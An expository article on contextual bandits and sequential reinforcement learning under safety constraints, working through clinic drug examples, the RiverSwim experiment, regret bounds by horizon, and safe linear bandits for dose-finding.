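# Contextual Bandits and Sequential Reinforcement Learning for Single Decisions under Safety Constraints

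## Single decisions, linked decisions and the kinds of safety limit

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. For each new case, a decision-maker sees some information, picks one of several actions and observes how that action turned out. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payout rates can learn about a machine only by playing it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives online advertising and clinical trials as typical uses.

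Reinforcement learning is the wider study of decision-makers that learn from the results of their own actions. Its sequential form also models how an action changes the situations that follow. For example, a drug that clears an infection today may weaken the patient's kidneys, and the doctor choosing next week's treatment has to take that into account.

Learning by trial on people means giving someone a treatment whose effects are not yet known. Designers therefore set a limit on harm. They must also decide what the limit applies to, and that choice can matter as much as the limit's value.

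### One case at a time

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe the contextual bandit as a protocol of T rounds. In round t the learner observes a context x_t (such as a patient's medical history), selects an action a_t, and observes a reward r_t, a number that scores the outcome. The average reward for a given context and action, f(x, a), is the same in every round, but the learner does not know it in advance. A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The best policy picks the action with the highest f(x, a) for each context.

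The learner sees only the outcome of the action it chose. For example, a doctor who prescribes one of two drugs never finds out what the other would have done for that patient on that day.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are type A and half are type B, and a test tells them apart. Drug 1 cures 80% of type A and 30% of type B. Drug 2 cures 50% of each. If the clinic must give everyone the same drug, its best choice is drug 1, which cures 55% overall. If it can use the test result, it gives drug 1 to type A and drug 2 to type B, and cures 65%. A plain bandit cannot gain these ten percentage points because it has no contexts and searches for one best action.

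### When an action changes the next case

A Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the bandit's contexts with states and adds a transition rule, which gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, the process runs in episodes that each begin in a random state. At each step the learner chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The episode ends after H steps, where H is the horizon, the number of linked decisions over which the learner adds up reward.

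Much of the theory turns on a quantity called Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define it for a policy π as

Q^π(s, a) = E_π[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H | S₁ = s, A₁ = a],

which is the expected total reward of an episode that starts with s and a and follows π from then on. Set H = 1 and every term after the first disappears:

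Q(s, a) = E[R | S = s, A = a].

This is the same as the bandit's f(x, a), so a contextual bandit is an MDP with horizon one. The superscript π also drops out because, with no later decisions, the learner's rule for making them doesn't matter.

Bellman's recursion, the standard way to compute the best achievable value at step h of an MDP, shows what the bandit drops:

Q*_h(s, a) = E[r_h + max over a′ of Q*_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a′)].

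The second term is zero in a bandit, but in an MDP it can outweigh the first and make an action with a lower immediate reward the right choice.

Strictly, the reduction holds when the contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which serves as the MDP's starting distribution. Foster and Rakhlin's bandit results also hold when the contexts arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks.

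### What "single-step" describes

Gazi and colleagues draw both models as causal diagrams, and only the MDP has an arrow from the action at time t to the state at time t + 1. Murphy writes the bandit condition as an equation in which the distribution of the next context does not depend on the previous context or action.

So "single-step" describes a causal structure, not how often the learner acts. A bandit learner may make a million decisions, and its knowledge carries over from one to the next. Murphy points out that the learner's beliefs about the reward function change from round to round, although its actions don't change the outside world, and that one can treat those beliefs as the state of an MDP. Trying drug 1 on today's patient changes what the clinic knows when tomorrow's patient arrives, but not who that patient is.

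In medicine, a practical way to tell single decisions from linked ones is often to check whether the same person comes back. Gazi and colleagues contrast adaptive experiments, where each decision usually concerns a new participant, with adaptive interventions, which make a sequence of decisions about each person. They say that a bandit model is commonly assumed for the experiments but is unlikely to suit the interventions.

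Although the MDP contains the bandit as a special case, it is not always the better choice, because learning gets harder as the horizon grows. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a "combination lock" in which, at each of H steps, one action moves the learner forward and the other ends its chance of reaching the only reward, which lies at the far end. A learner that picks between the two at random reaches the reward once in 2^H episodes on average, which is one in two for H = 1 and about one in a million for H = 20. Better exploration reduces the number of episodes needed to a polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and actions, but the learner still has far more to find out than in a bandit. Foster and Rakhlin call the theory of exploration essentially complete for one-decision problems and treat long horizons as the research frontier.

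Many MDPs have no fixed end, so their designers multiply each later reward by a further factor γ below one, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). The learner looks about ten decisions ahead at γ = 0.9 and considers only the current decision at γ = 0, like a bandit. Gazi and colleagues list using a shorter horizon than the true one among the ways to cope with scarce data, because the learner can optimize the slightly wrong objective more reliably. A bandit model can therefore be reasonable for a problem with some delayed effects, provided somebody has checked that those effects are small.

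### Learning while choosing

A clinic that does not know its drugs' cure rates might give whichever drug has done best so far, but this greedy approach can fail badly. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one action gives a reward of ½ every time, and a better one gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each once. With probability ¼, the better action gives nothing on its only trial, so its recorded average is zero and the learner never tries it again. In every round after that, the learner gets ¼ less on average than the better action would have given.

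Regret measures this loss. It is the reward of the best policy minus the reward of the learner, summed over the rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [f(x_t, π*(x_t)) − f(x_t, a_t)].

When the greedy learner gets stuck, its regret grows in proportion to T. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. To achieve this, the learner has to explore, which means taking some actions because their value is uncertain.

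The learner can use confidence bounds to decide which actions to try. A confidence bound is the end of a range that contains the true value with high probability. For an action that the learner has tried n times, with rewards between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin's range extends √(2 log(2T²A/δ) / n) either side of the observed average, where A is the number of actions and δ is the tolerated chance of error. Four times as many trials halve the width. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm picks the action with the highest upper bound. The learner loses little if that action is good, and otherwise gains an observation that narrows the range. In the example above, one failure would leave the better action's upper bound well over ½, so the algorithm would try it again. UCB's regret grows roughly as √(AT), and in the worst case no algorithm can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor.

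Thompson sampling reaches a similar balance through random choice. It starts from a prior belief, updates it with the data, and picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. It therefore keeps trying actions that might still be best, and chooses an action less often as evidence against it grows.

When contexts are detailed, no two patients match exactly, so counting past trials on identical patients doesn't help. The learner can instead fit a model to all its past data, keep every candidate model that fits nearly as well as the best one, and use the highest prediction among them as the upper bound. This works for linear models but can fail for more general ones.

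Foster and Rakhlin's bounds on regret hold even if the bandit model is wrong and the learner's actions influence later contexts, because regret only measures how well the learner chose in each context that occurred. Regret doesn't count the harm an action does by making later contexts worse. A clinic would have zero regret if it got the best immediate result from each patient each time, even if its treatments made patients sicker by the next visit.

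Regret also adds up lost reward over the whole run, regardless of when the loss occurs, so minimizing it doesn't prevent a learner from harming the first fifty patients to benefit the next five thousand. Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a good regret guarantee may still perform very poorly early on, when it has little data, and that in healthcare those early decisions affect real people.

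### Who the limit protects

To define a safety limit, designers give each action a second number, called its cost, that measures harm. In the clinic, the harm is side effects, which drug 1 causes in 20% of type A patients and 10% of type B patients. Drug 2 causes them in 5% of each type.

| Policy | Cured | Side effects, type A | Side effects, type B | Side effects, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
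| Drug 2 for everyone | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Drug 1 for everyone | 55% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Drug 1 for type A, drug 2 for type B | 65% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Drug 1 for a random two thirds of type A, drug 2 for the rest | 60% | 15% | 5% | 10% |

An average limit caps the harm averaged over contexts or over time. If it is set at 15%, it allows the policy that cures 65% of patients, because that policy's side-effect rate averages 12.5%, so the limit doesn't lower the cure rate. A per-round limit (a "stage-wise constraint" in the research literature) has to hold at every decision. A 15% limit for every patient type rules out drug 1 for type A. Type B patients could have drug 1, since their side-effect rate is 10%, but it cures fewer of them than drug 2 does. Everyone therefore gets drug 2, and the cure rate falls from 65% to 50%.

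Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, argue for the stricter reading because an average allows slack in one context to offset a violation in another. Type A patients run a 20% risk, and the clinic's figures look acceptable only because the risk for type B patients is low. The average also depends on the mix of patients. If type A grows beyond two thirds of the patients, the same policy breaks the 15% limit, even though the clinic treats each type as before.

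One argument against the per-type limit is that the type A patients who bear the risk also gain from drug 1, which gives them an 80% chance of cure instead of 50%. Many of them might want it. The limit seems a poor trade-off if the side effect is a rash, but more reasonable if it is liver failure. Because the mathematics assumes the limit, it cannot show whether the limit is justified.

The 50% figure assumes that each type gets one fixed drug, but Hu and colleagues apply their limit to the expected cost of a randomised decision. If the clinic gives drug 1 to type A patients with probability two thirds, their risk before the draw is ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 5% = 15%, exactly at the limit, and the overall cure rate rises to 60%. A patient who draws drug 1 still faces a 20% risk, so a hospital ethics board might not accept randomisation as protection. Hu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers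 the probabilities the learner sets, and that a single action or outcome can exceed the limit.

### Expected harm and actual harm

Expected cost is the mean harm of an action, and realised cost is the harm that occurs on one occasion. The distinction hardly matters for an all-or-nothing harm, because keeping the mean below 15% also keeps the chance of the event below 15%. It matters when harm comes in degrees. If a dose's mean toxicity is exactly at the limit and toxicity varies symmetrically around that mean, about half of the patients will exceed the limit.

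Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore put the per-round limit on realised cost. The toxicity C must satisfy P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is the limit and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. In their model a larger dose raises both the mean toxicity and its spread, so doses must be lower to allow for random variation. In simulations with ten different limits, a method that controlled only expected cost exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, while theirs did so in 0.02%. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the older one was not designed to control single outcomes, but it shows that individual rounds can often exceed the limit when only expected cost is controlled.

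### Totals and comparisons

A budget caps a total, and the decisions stop when it runs out. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. Suppose the clinic runs a trial of 1,000 patients that must stop after 100 side effects. The policy that cures 65% causes about 125 side effects per thousand patients, so it would use up the budget after about 800 patients, with about 520 cured and 200 untreated. Giving drug 1 to only two thirds of type A patients makes the budget last for roughly the whole trial and cures about 600 people.

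A budget restores some of the links between decisions that the bandit model leaves out. The patients are still independent, but the right choice for today's patient depends on how much of the budget earlier decisions used, so the remaining budget acts like a state in an MDP. A limit on average cost over time has the same effect, but weaker, because a low cost in one month allows a higher cost in a later one. Among limits on cost, only a per-round limit allows each decision to be made separately.

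A baseline limit requires the learner not to do much worse than an existing policy. Researchers call bandits with such a limit "conservative", and Hu and colleagues describe them as comparing cumulative performance with a baseline. Suppose the clinic now gives everyone drug 2 and requires its expected total of cures to stay at or above 90% of what drug 2 would have achieved, or 45% per patient. Giving drug 1 to a type B patient falls 15 points short of that 45%, and each patient on drug 2 exceeds it by 5, so the clinic must treat three patients with drug 2 before each such experiment. This limit applies only to the cure rate, so side effects would need a separate one.

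### Staying within a limit before the costs are known

The examples so far have used the true side-effect rates, but a learner starts without knowing them. Under a per-round limit, the learner cannot simply try a drug to find out how harmful it is. Designers usually start it with a known safe action, which is certain to respect the limit. Hu and colleagues assume an action with a known level of harm below the limit, such as a conservative treatment. Dragazis and Pacchiano use a dose of zero.

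Suppose the clinic knows that drug 2 causes side effects in 5% of patients and knows nothing about drug 1, which might harm everyone who takes it. It can still give drug 1 with probability 10%, because even in that worst case the risk before the draw is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%. The results narrow the range of plausible harm, and if drug 1 proves less harmful than the worst case, the clinic can raise the probability. Algorithms of this kind estimate reward optimistically, using its upper confidence bound, and cost pessimistically, using its worst plausible value. Their guarantees hold with high probability, and only if the model of cost is right.

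The definition of regret also has to change. The learner is now compared with the best policy under the same limit, since a policy that ignores the limit would be an unfair benchmark. With one fixed drug per type and a 15% cap for each, a clinic that gives everybody drug 2 has zero regret, although an unrestricted clinic would cure 65%.

When decisions are linked, a limit can also apply to the whole sequence. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven forms of limit, from a cap on expected total cost over an episode to a cap that must hold at every step with certainty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) rates per-step limits, such as a maximum dose at each administration, as much harder to satisfy than cumulative ones. But a cap on each dose still lets the total grow with the number of doses.

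## The RiverSwim experiment: what it costs to choose the wrong model

Designers often don't know whether a learner's actions will affect the contexts it encounters later. A bandit algorithm doesn't account for these effects, which is a mistake when they exist, and a sequential algorithm uses up data testing for them even when they don't. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, simulated both mistakes and built a learner that infers from its own data which model fits.

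### The river and its bandit twin

RiverSwim is a small test problem for sequential learners. A swimmer occupies one of six positions (the states) along a river, and at each step swims left with the current or right against it. Swimming left always succeeds, while swimming right often makes no progress. The swimmer receives a small reward at the left end, a large one at the right end, and none in between. An episode lasts 100 steps.

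Suppose the small reward is 0.005 and the large one is 1. A swimmer that stays at the left end collects 0.5 in an episode. One that heads right and advances one position every third step reaches the right end after about 15 steps. Even if the current then keeps it from the reward half the time, it collects more than 40.

Zhang and colleagues also built a bandit version of this river with the same six states and the same rewards. After any action, the swimmer is equally likely to land in any of the six states, so planning is useless and the best action in each state is the one with the higher immediate reward.

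The experiment tested two Thompson sampling learners in both environments. The bandit learner estimates only the immediate reward of each action in each state. The MDP learner also estimates where each action leads, and plans over the whole episode. Over 100 repetitions, each learner had clearly lower regret in the environment that matched its model.

The bandit learner fails in the real river because it records only the immediate reward for each action at each position. At the left end, swimming left earns 0.005 and swimming right earns nothing, so it learns to swim left. In the middle, neither action is rewarded, so it learns no preference and the current carries it back. It may reach the right end a few times by luck and learn that swimming right is rewarded there, but its records don't connect that reward with the decision to set out from the left end. More data only strengthens its preference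 for swimming left at the left end, so it loses about the same amount of reward in every episode.

In the twin, the MDP learner is at a disadvantage because it has more to estimate. Both learners need 12 average rewards, one for each action in each state. The MDP learner also needs 12 probability distributions over six next states, which adds 60 unknown numbers. Suppose it has tried each action ten times at the left end, and by chance landed at the right end three times after swimming right and once after swimming left. The true probability is one in six for both actions. In its raw counts, swimming right appears to add 0.2 to the chance of the large reward, which looks far better than a certain reward of 0.005. So it gives up the small reward and swims right until further tries correct the estimate.

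An MDP learner can represent the twin, so with enough data it finds the best policy there. More data does not correct a bandit learner's mistake in the river, because its model cannot represent that environment. The MDP learner is therefore the better choice when data are plentiful, but a trial with a few hundred participants may end before the learner's estimates have settled.

### Testing whether actions matter

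The learner that Zhang and colleagues propose, BHT-RL (for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing), keeps both algorithms running and weighs two hypotheses. Under the bandit hypothesis, the next state may depend on the current state but not on the action:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s) for every action a.

Under the MDP hypothesis, the action affects the transition probabilities in at least one state. The designer sets a prior probability for the bandit hypothesis, and the learner updates it from the transitions it observes.

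As a small example, suppose a health app has a user who is ignoring it. The app sent a message on ten such days, and the user was engaged at the next check after three of them. It sent nothing on ten others, and the user was engaged at the next check after seven. If every engagement rate is equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a particular sequence of n days with k engaged outcomes is 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from n. The bandit hypothesis has one rate for all 20 days, so the probability is 1 / (21 × C(20, 10)), or about 1 in 3.9 million. The MDP hypothesis has a separate rate for each action, so the probability is 1 / (11 × C(10, 3))², or about 1 in 1.7 million. The data are 2.2 times as likely under the MDP hypothesis, which lowers a 50% prior probability for the bandit to 31%.

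With four times as much data in the same proportions, the bandit's probability falls to 0.6%. If the user had been engaged on five days out of ten under each action, it would have risen to 66%, because the two-rate model allows for many differences between the actions that would not have appeared in the data.

At the start of each episode, BHT-RL picks the bandit algorithm with probability equal to the current probability of the bandit hypothesis, and otherwise picks the MDP algorithm. It uses that algorithm for the whole episode, then updates both algorithms with the results. A prior of 1 on the bandit hypothesis gives a pure bandit learner and a prior of 0 gives a pure MDP learner, so the prior sets how much evidence the designer wants before the learner starts planning ahead. The experiments used a prior of 0.5.

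When both component algorithms use Thompson sampling, BHT-RL is itself Thompson sampling with a two-part prior, so the known regret bound for MDPs applies to it. That bound is no better than the plain MDP learner's, so the case for the test depends on the simulations. The bound also holds on average over problems drawn from the prior, which the designer has to specify correctly.

### Environments in between

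Real problems are rarely pure cases, so Zhang and colleagues blended the two rivers:

P_λ = (1 − λ) P_bandit + λ P_MDP.

At λ = 0 the swimmer is in the twin, at λ = 1 it is in the real river, and in between its actions have some effect on where it goes. BHT-RL beat the worse of the two single-model learners at every λ, and for most values it did about as well as the better one. It also had lower regret than UBEV-S and EULER, two earlier algorithms also designed to perform well in both kinds of environment. Zhang and colleagues think the confidence bounds those two rely on were too loose.

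The experiment was repeated in a simulated health app that decides several times a day whether to send a message encouraging a walk. It has 24 states, which combine time of day, weather, whether the user is engaged, and whether the user has met a step goal. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the period after the decision. A message can't change the weather or the time, so the test uses only engagement and the step goal, which makes it faster.

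Sending a message always increases immediate walking slightly. It also keeps engaged users engaged, but makes users who are ignoring the app more likely to keep ignoring it. (The printed transition tables swap the two actions, so the figures here follow the description.) For a disengaged user who has missed the goal, a message adds at most 0.025 to the immediate reward. It also lowers the chance that the user is engaged next time from 30% to 20%, which reduces the expected reward at the next decision by about 0.21. A bandit learner optimizes only the immediate reward, so it sends the message every time.

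The exception to BHT-RL's good results also came from this app, where the plain MDP learner beat it at intermediate values of λ. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test. In the app, a message changes the probability of any one combination of engagement and step goal by at most 15 percentage points, a much weaker effect than a stroke has in the river. Weak effects take many episodes to detect, and until then BHT-RL often acts as a bandit. Here the effect was large enough that ignoring it raised regret. Designers of real trials face the same difficulty with delayed effects, usually with far less data.

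The test also assumes that the environment's rules stay the same over time, and it needs either a short list of states or a trusted model of how continuous states evolve.

### Is sequential learning harder in general?

RiverSwim is only one problem, so theorists have also studied the worst-case regret over all problems of a given size. They ask whether it must be higher for K episodes of H linked decisions than for K single decisions. With S contexts, A actions and K single decisions, every bandit algorithm has regret of at least about √(SAK) on some problem, and good algorithms come close to that. For the comparison, theorists assume that the total reward in an episode is at most one, so that longer episodes don't have more regret simply because there is more reward to lose.

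In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal pointed out that people regard long horizons as very hard, yet the best results hardly depended on the horizon. They suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove a lower bound that grows with the horizon H. They conjectured that with S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least SAH/ε² episodes, against SA/ε² for a bandit. With 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, that would mean 4,000 decisions for a bandit and 400,000 episodes for an MDP with a horizon of 100. These figures, like those below, ignore constants and logarithms.

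*Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (Wang et al., 2020) disproved the conjecture by giving an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon H. Its bound of S⁵A⁴/ε³ is 25.6 billion episodes in the same example, and its running time is exponential, so the result is only theoretical. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) then gave a fast algorithm with regret of about √(SAK) + S²A, again with only logarithmic dependence on H. Its bound for the example is 8,000 episodes, twice the bandit's figure.

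*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the remaining logarithm of H. The value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so one set of estimated transition probabilities has to be accurate for H different value functions. Guarding against an error in each of them adds the logarithm. But with fewer steps left, a state's value can only stay the same or fall. If the learner rounds every value down to the nearest hundredth, ten states can produce at most 1,001 different lists of values, however long the episode is. The full proof uses the same idea with a subtler kind of rounding. The resulting regret is about √(SAK) + S⁸A³.

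| Result | Regret after K episodes | Dependence on horizon | Second term for S = 10, A = 4 | First term is larger after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit lower bound | √(SAK) | none | none | n/a |
| Zhang, Ji and Du | √(SAK) + S²A | logarithmic | 400 | 4,000 episodes |
| Zhou and colleagues | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | none | 6.4 billion | about 10¹⁸ episodes |

In the last row, the first term dominates for very large K, and the bound for an MDP is then no worse than for a bandit. But the second term, 10⁸ × 4³, is 6.4 billion, and √(40K) doesn't reach that until K is about 10¹⁸. Since an episode's total reward is at most one, regret can never exceed K, so the bound is uninformative for the first 6.4 billion episodes. The 2020 bound is far more useful for any realistic horizon H, because log H is small. The newer bound matters when H is so large that even its logarithm is large.

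These are upper bounds, so they guarantee that regret will be no worse but don't prove that any learner needs so much data. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could eliminate the second term, which would make MDPs no harder than bandits in this sense. They also suggest trying to prove that some such term is unavoidable. Gazi and colleagues warn more generally that worst-case bounds are often far too conservative for real applications. They also note that nobody can measure regret in a real deployment, because that would require knowing the best policy.

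The results also assume that the learner can list the states and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode. The second assumption is much of the reason a long horizon adds so little regret, because each episode provides H observations of the same unknown probabilities. If the probabilities can differ from step to step, the learner has H separate sets to estimate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that regret must then grow as √(H³AK) even with two states, up to a ceiling of HK. Dividing by H to bring the total reward back to one leaves √(HAK). At a horizon of 100, that is ten times the bandit's rate, so a learner needs 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. This would apply to a treatment whose effect changes over the course of an illness, unless the state includes the stage of the illness, which makes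 S larger.

The theorems also compare K episodes with K single decisions, so at a horizon of 100 the MDP learner makes 100 times as many decisions for the same regret, and any of them might do irreversible harm. The comparison is different for RiverSwim's twin, because each of its episodes contains 100 separate decisions. A learner that knows they are separate gets 100 bandit rounds from each episode. If each round gives a reward of at most 1/H, its regret is about √(SA × HK)/H = √(SAK/H), which is a tenth of √(SAK) when H = 100. Knowing that a problem is a bandit can therefore reduce regret, even though the worst-case rates for bandits and MDPs are nearly the same.

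### When no two contexts are alike

Those bounds all grow with the number of states, which makes them useless when the context is a medical record. Suppose there are a million possible patient profiles, four treatments and a million patients. A clinic that ran a separate bandit for each profile would see most profiles about once. Its regret bound would be √(4 × 10⁶ × 10⁶), or two million, which is more than the total reward available.

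A bandit learner can avoid this by learning a model of the reward. Foster and Rakhlin show that if the true reward function is in a set F of candidate models, regret over T rounds can be as low as about √(AT log|F|), however many contexts there are. With a million candidate models, log|F| is about 14 and the bound for the clinic is roughly 7,400, or 0.7% of a million. SquareCB, the method that achieves this, fits a prediction model to past data and usually takes the action that looks best. It tries each other action with a probability that shrinks the further its predicted reward falls below the best. Unlike confidence bounds, this works for any set of candidate models, and companies including Uber and Expedia have deployed SquareCB or the rule behind it. The guarantee requires the true reward function to be in the set or, in practice, close to a model in it.

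The same assumption is not enough in an MDP. Foster and Rakhlin describe a family of S possible MDPs with S states and only two actions. Even a learner that knows the true MDP is in this family has regret of at least about √(min(S, 2^H) × T) on some of its members. For example, 20 successive choices between two actions can lead to about a million endpoints, and each candidate MDP has its highest reward at a different one. An episode visits only one endpoint and reveals almost nothing about the others, so a short description of the possibilities doesn't help. In a bandit with two actions and as many candidate models, a learner would need tens of thousands of times fewer rounds to reach the same average regret.

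The same gap between bandits and MDPs appears in linear models. A bandit learner can learn efficiently if the reward is a linear function of d known features. In an MDP, even if the long-term value Q* is linear in known features, the learner may need a number of episodes exponential in d or in the horizon. Linearity lets the learner extrapolate from states whose long-term value it knows, but learning that value for even a few states can take exponentially many episodes.

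Designers of sequential learners must therefore make an assumption about how states evolve. One option is a low-rank MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the current state and action. The value of acting now is then linear in those features too, whatever the learner's current estimates of later values, so it can be learned by ordinary regression. This assumption is much stronger than a linear reward, and harder to check for a patient than for a simulated robot. So for single decisions with rich contexts, a bandit model often has a usable guarantee where an MDP model has none, though the guarantee covers only immediate reward.

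### A short horizon as protection against overfitting

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains that a shorter planning horizon can help when data are scarce because it guards against overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. The paper distinguishes two discount factors. The first is part of the problem and determines how much later rewards actually count. The learner plans with the second, γ, which the designer can set lower than the first.

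Their argument depends on how many policies could be best for some set of transition probabilities when the rewards are fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. It doesn't depend on the transitions, so errors in estimating them can't affect it. As γ rises the set can only grow, and for γ close enough to one it contains at least A^(S−2) policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A learner choosing among that many from a few observations may well pick one that looks good by chance.

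For a problem whose own discount factor is γ_eval, they bound the loss by a sum of two terms. The first is proportional to

(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)],

which is the price of ignoring the future, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the price of a poor model. It rises with γ and with the number of candidate policies, and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The sum is usually smallest somewhere in between, and the best γ rises as data accumulate.

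The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. At γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0, the first term alone is 99 times the largest single reward, while no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. But simulations showed the same pattern. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, estimated each from between 2 and 20 observations per state and action, and planned with different values of γ. Longer planning always looked better when judged by the estimated model. In the true MDP, performance first improved and then got worse as γ increased, and it peaked at a higher γ when the learner had more data.

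Choosing a bandit learner for an MDP amounts to setting γ = 0, which is the strongest protection of this kind and often more than a designer needs. In a version of RiverSwim with no current, every stroke moves the swimmer one position. Staying at the left end is worth 0.005/(1 − γ), and swimming to the right end, five strokes away, is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ). Swimming right is better once γ exceeds about 0.35, far below 0.99. A current raises that threshold, but a designer can still shorten the horizon considerably before staying at the left end becomes the better choice.

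How far the horizon can safely be shortened depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study learners with an accurate model, for which a short horizon can only do harm, and identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the harm. A designer who doesn't know whether a problem has these properties can use data to choose the horizon. BHT-RL does this crudely. It cuts the horizon to one each time it picks the bandit algorithm, which it does less often as evidence accumulates that actions affect later states.

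## Choosing a drug dose when every patient's toxicity is limited

When a clinic gives each patient a single dose, choosing the dose is a one-step problem, so a bandit learner doesn't need to consider how it affects later decisions. But the learner may harm patients while it learns. A higher dose usually brings both more benefit and more toxicity, so a doctor who knew both effects would often give the highest dose within the toxicity limit. The learner has to find that dose by treating patients, without exceeding the limit along the way.

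The standard model of this problem is the safe linear bandit, which Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, introduce with a trial of drug cocktails. An action x lists the doses of d drugs. Its mean benefit is θ·x, a weighted sum of the doses, and its mean harm is μ·x, which might be the expected fall in a liver-function score. The learner knows neither set of weights. After each treatment it observes that patient's benefit and harm, which vary randomly around the means. It must keep

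μ·x ≤ τ

for every patient, and must succeed over the whole trial with a high probability, such as 95%.

The weighted sums are a strong assumption because they imply that doubling every dose doubles both the benefit and the harm, and that the drugs don't interact. But this assumption lets the learner predict the harm of a high dose from results at low doses.

### How the safe range grows

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, combine optimism about benefit with pessimism about harm. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, takes four steps for each patient:

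1. It estimates θ and μ by least squares from the results of all earlier patients.
2. It builds a confidence set around each estimate, which contains all the weights that fit the data nearly as well.
3. It works out the worst plausible harm of each available action and discards every action for which this exceeds τ.
4. It picks the remaining action with the highest plausible benefit.

The worst plausible harm in step 3 is

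μ̂·x + β√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

where μ̂ is the estimate of μ. The matrix Σ sums xxᵀ over all past actions, plus a small constant term, and β depends on the confidence level and grows very slowly with the number of patients. The square root is large for combinations unlike those that earlier patients received, so the learner avoids them until it has better evidence. The available actions can differ from patient to patient, which is how this model takes account of context.

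Suppose a drug has a dose x between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.3 on mean harm. The true harm per unit of dose is 0.5, so the highest safe dose is 0.6. The learner starts with only an upper bound of 1 on the harm per unit, so its first dose is 0.3. Individual results vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the learner uses a range of two standard errors on either side of its estimate. (The algorithms use wider ranges, which remain valid when the learner checks them after every patient.) If the estimate after 100 patients is exactly right, the range for the harm per unit is 0.5 ± 0.13. The worst plausible value is 0.63, which allows a dose of 0.47.

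The next 100 patients receive that dose. They provide 2.5 times as much information as the first 100, because a larger dose has a larger effect against the same background variation. The range narrows to 0.5 ± 0.07 and the permitted dose rises to 0.53. The permitted dose approaches 0.6 as data accumulate, and never exceeds it as long as the true value stays inside the range. The real algorithm adjusts the dose after every patient, so the increase is gradual.

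### Why the learner needs a safe starting point

Because the limit already applies to the first patient, Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for their problem. They assume that the action's mean reward r₀ and mean cost c₀ are known, as they might be for a hospital's standard treatment. If they aren't, the learner can estimate them by repeating the safe action at first. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes a similar assumption for sequential problems, which require a whole policy known to be safe.

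The learner needs both a safe starting point and a way to move gradually from it to better actions. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, do this by blending known safe actions with exploratory ones when the safety limit is a minimum expected reward. Pacchiano and colleagues require a set of actions they call star-convex, in which every point on the straight line between the safe action and any other available action is also available. Doses of one drug satisfy this, since a clinic that can give doses of 0 and 1 can also give 0.3.

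A choice between separate drugs doesn't satisfy this condition. Years of giving drug A provide no information about the toxicity of drug B, and the first patient to receive drug B might have toxicity above the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that no learner can solve this version of the problem if the limit applies to every action. They instead apply the limit to the expected toxicity of a random choice between the drugs, so the learner can give drug B with a small probability, as the clinic did in the earlier example.

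### What caution costs

In an ordinary bandit, optimism guarantees that the chosen action's estimated reward is at least as high as the best action's true reward. A safe learner lacks this guarantee because the best dose may lie outside the range it can so far show to be safe. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) similarly divides regret into a part due to optimistic choices and a part due to staying within the limit.

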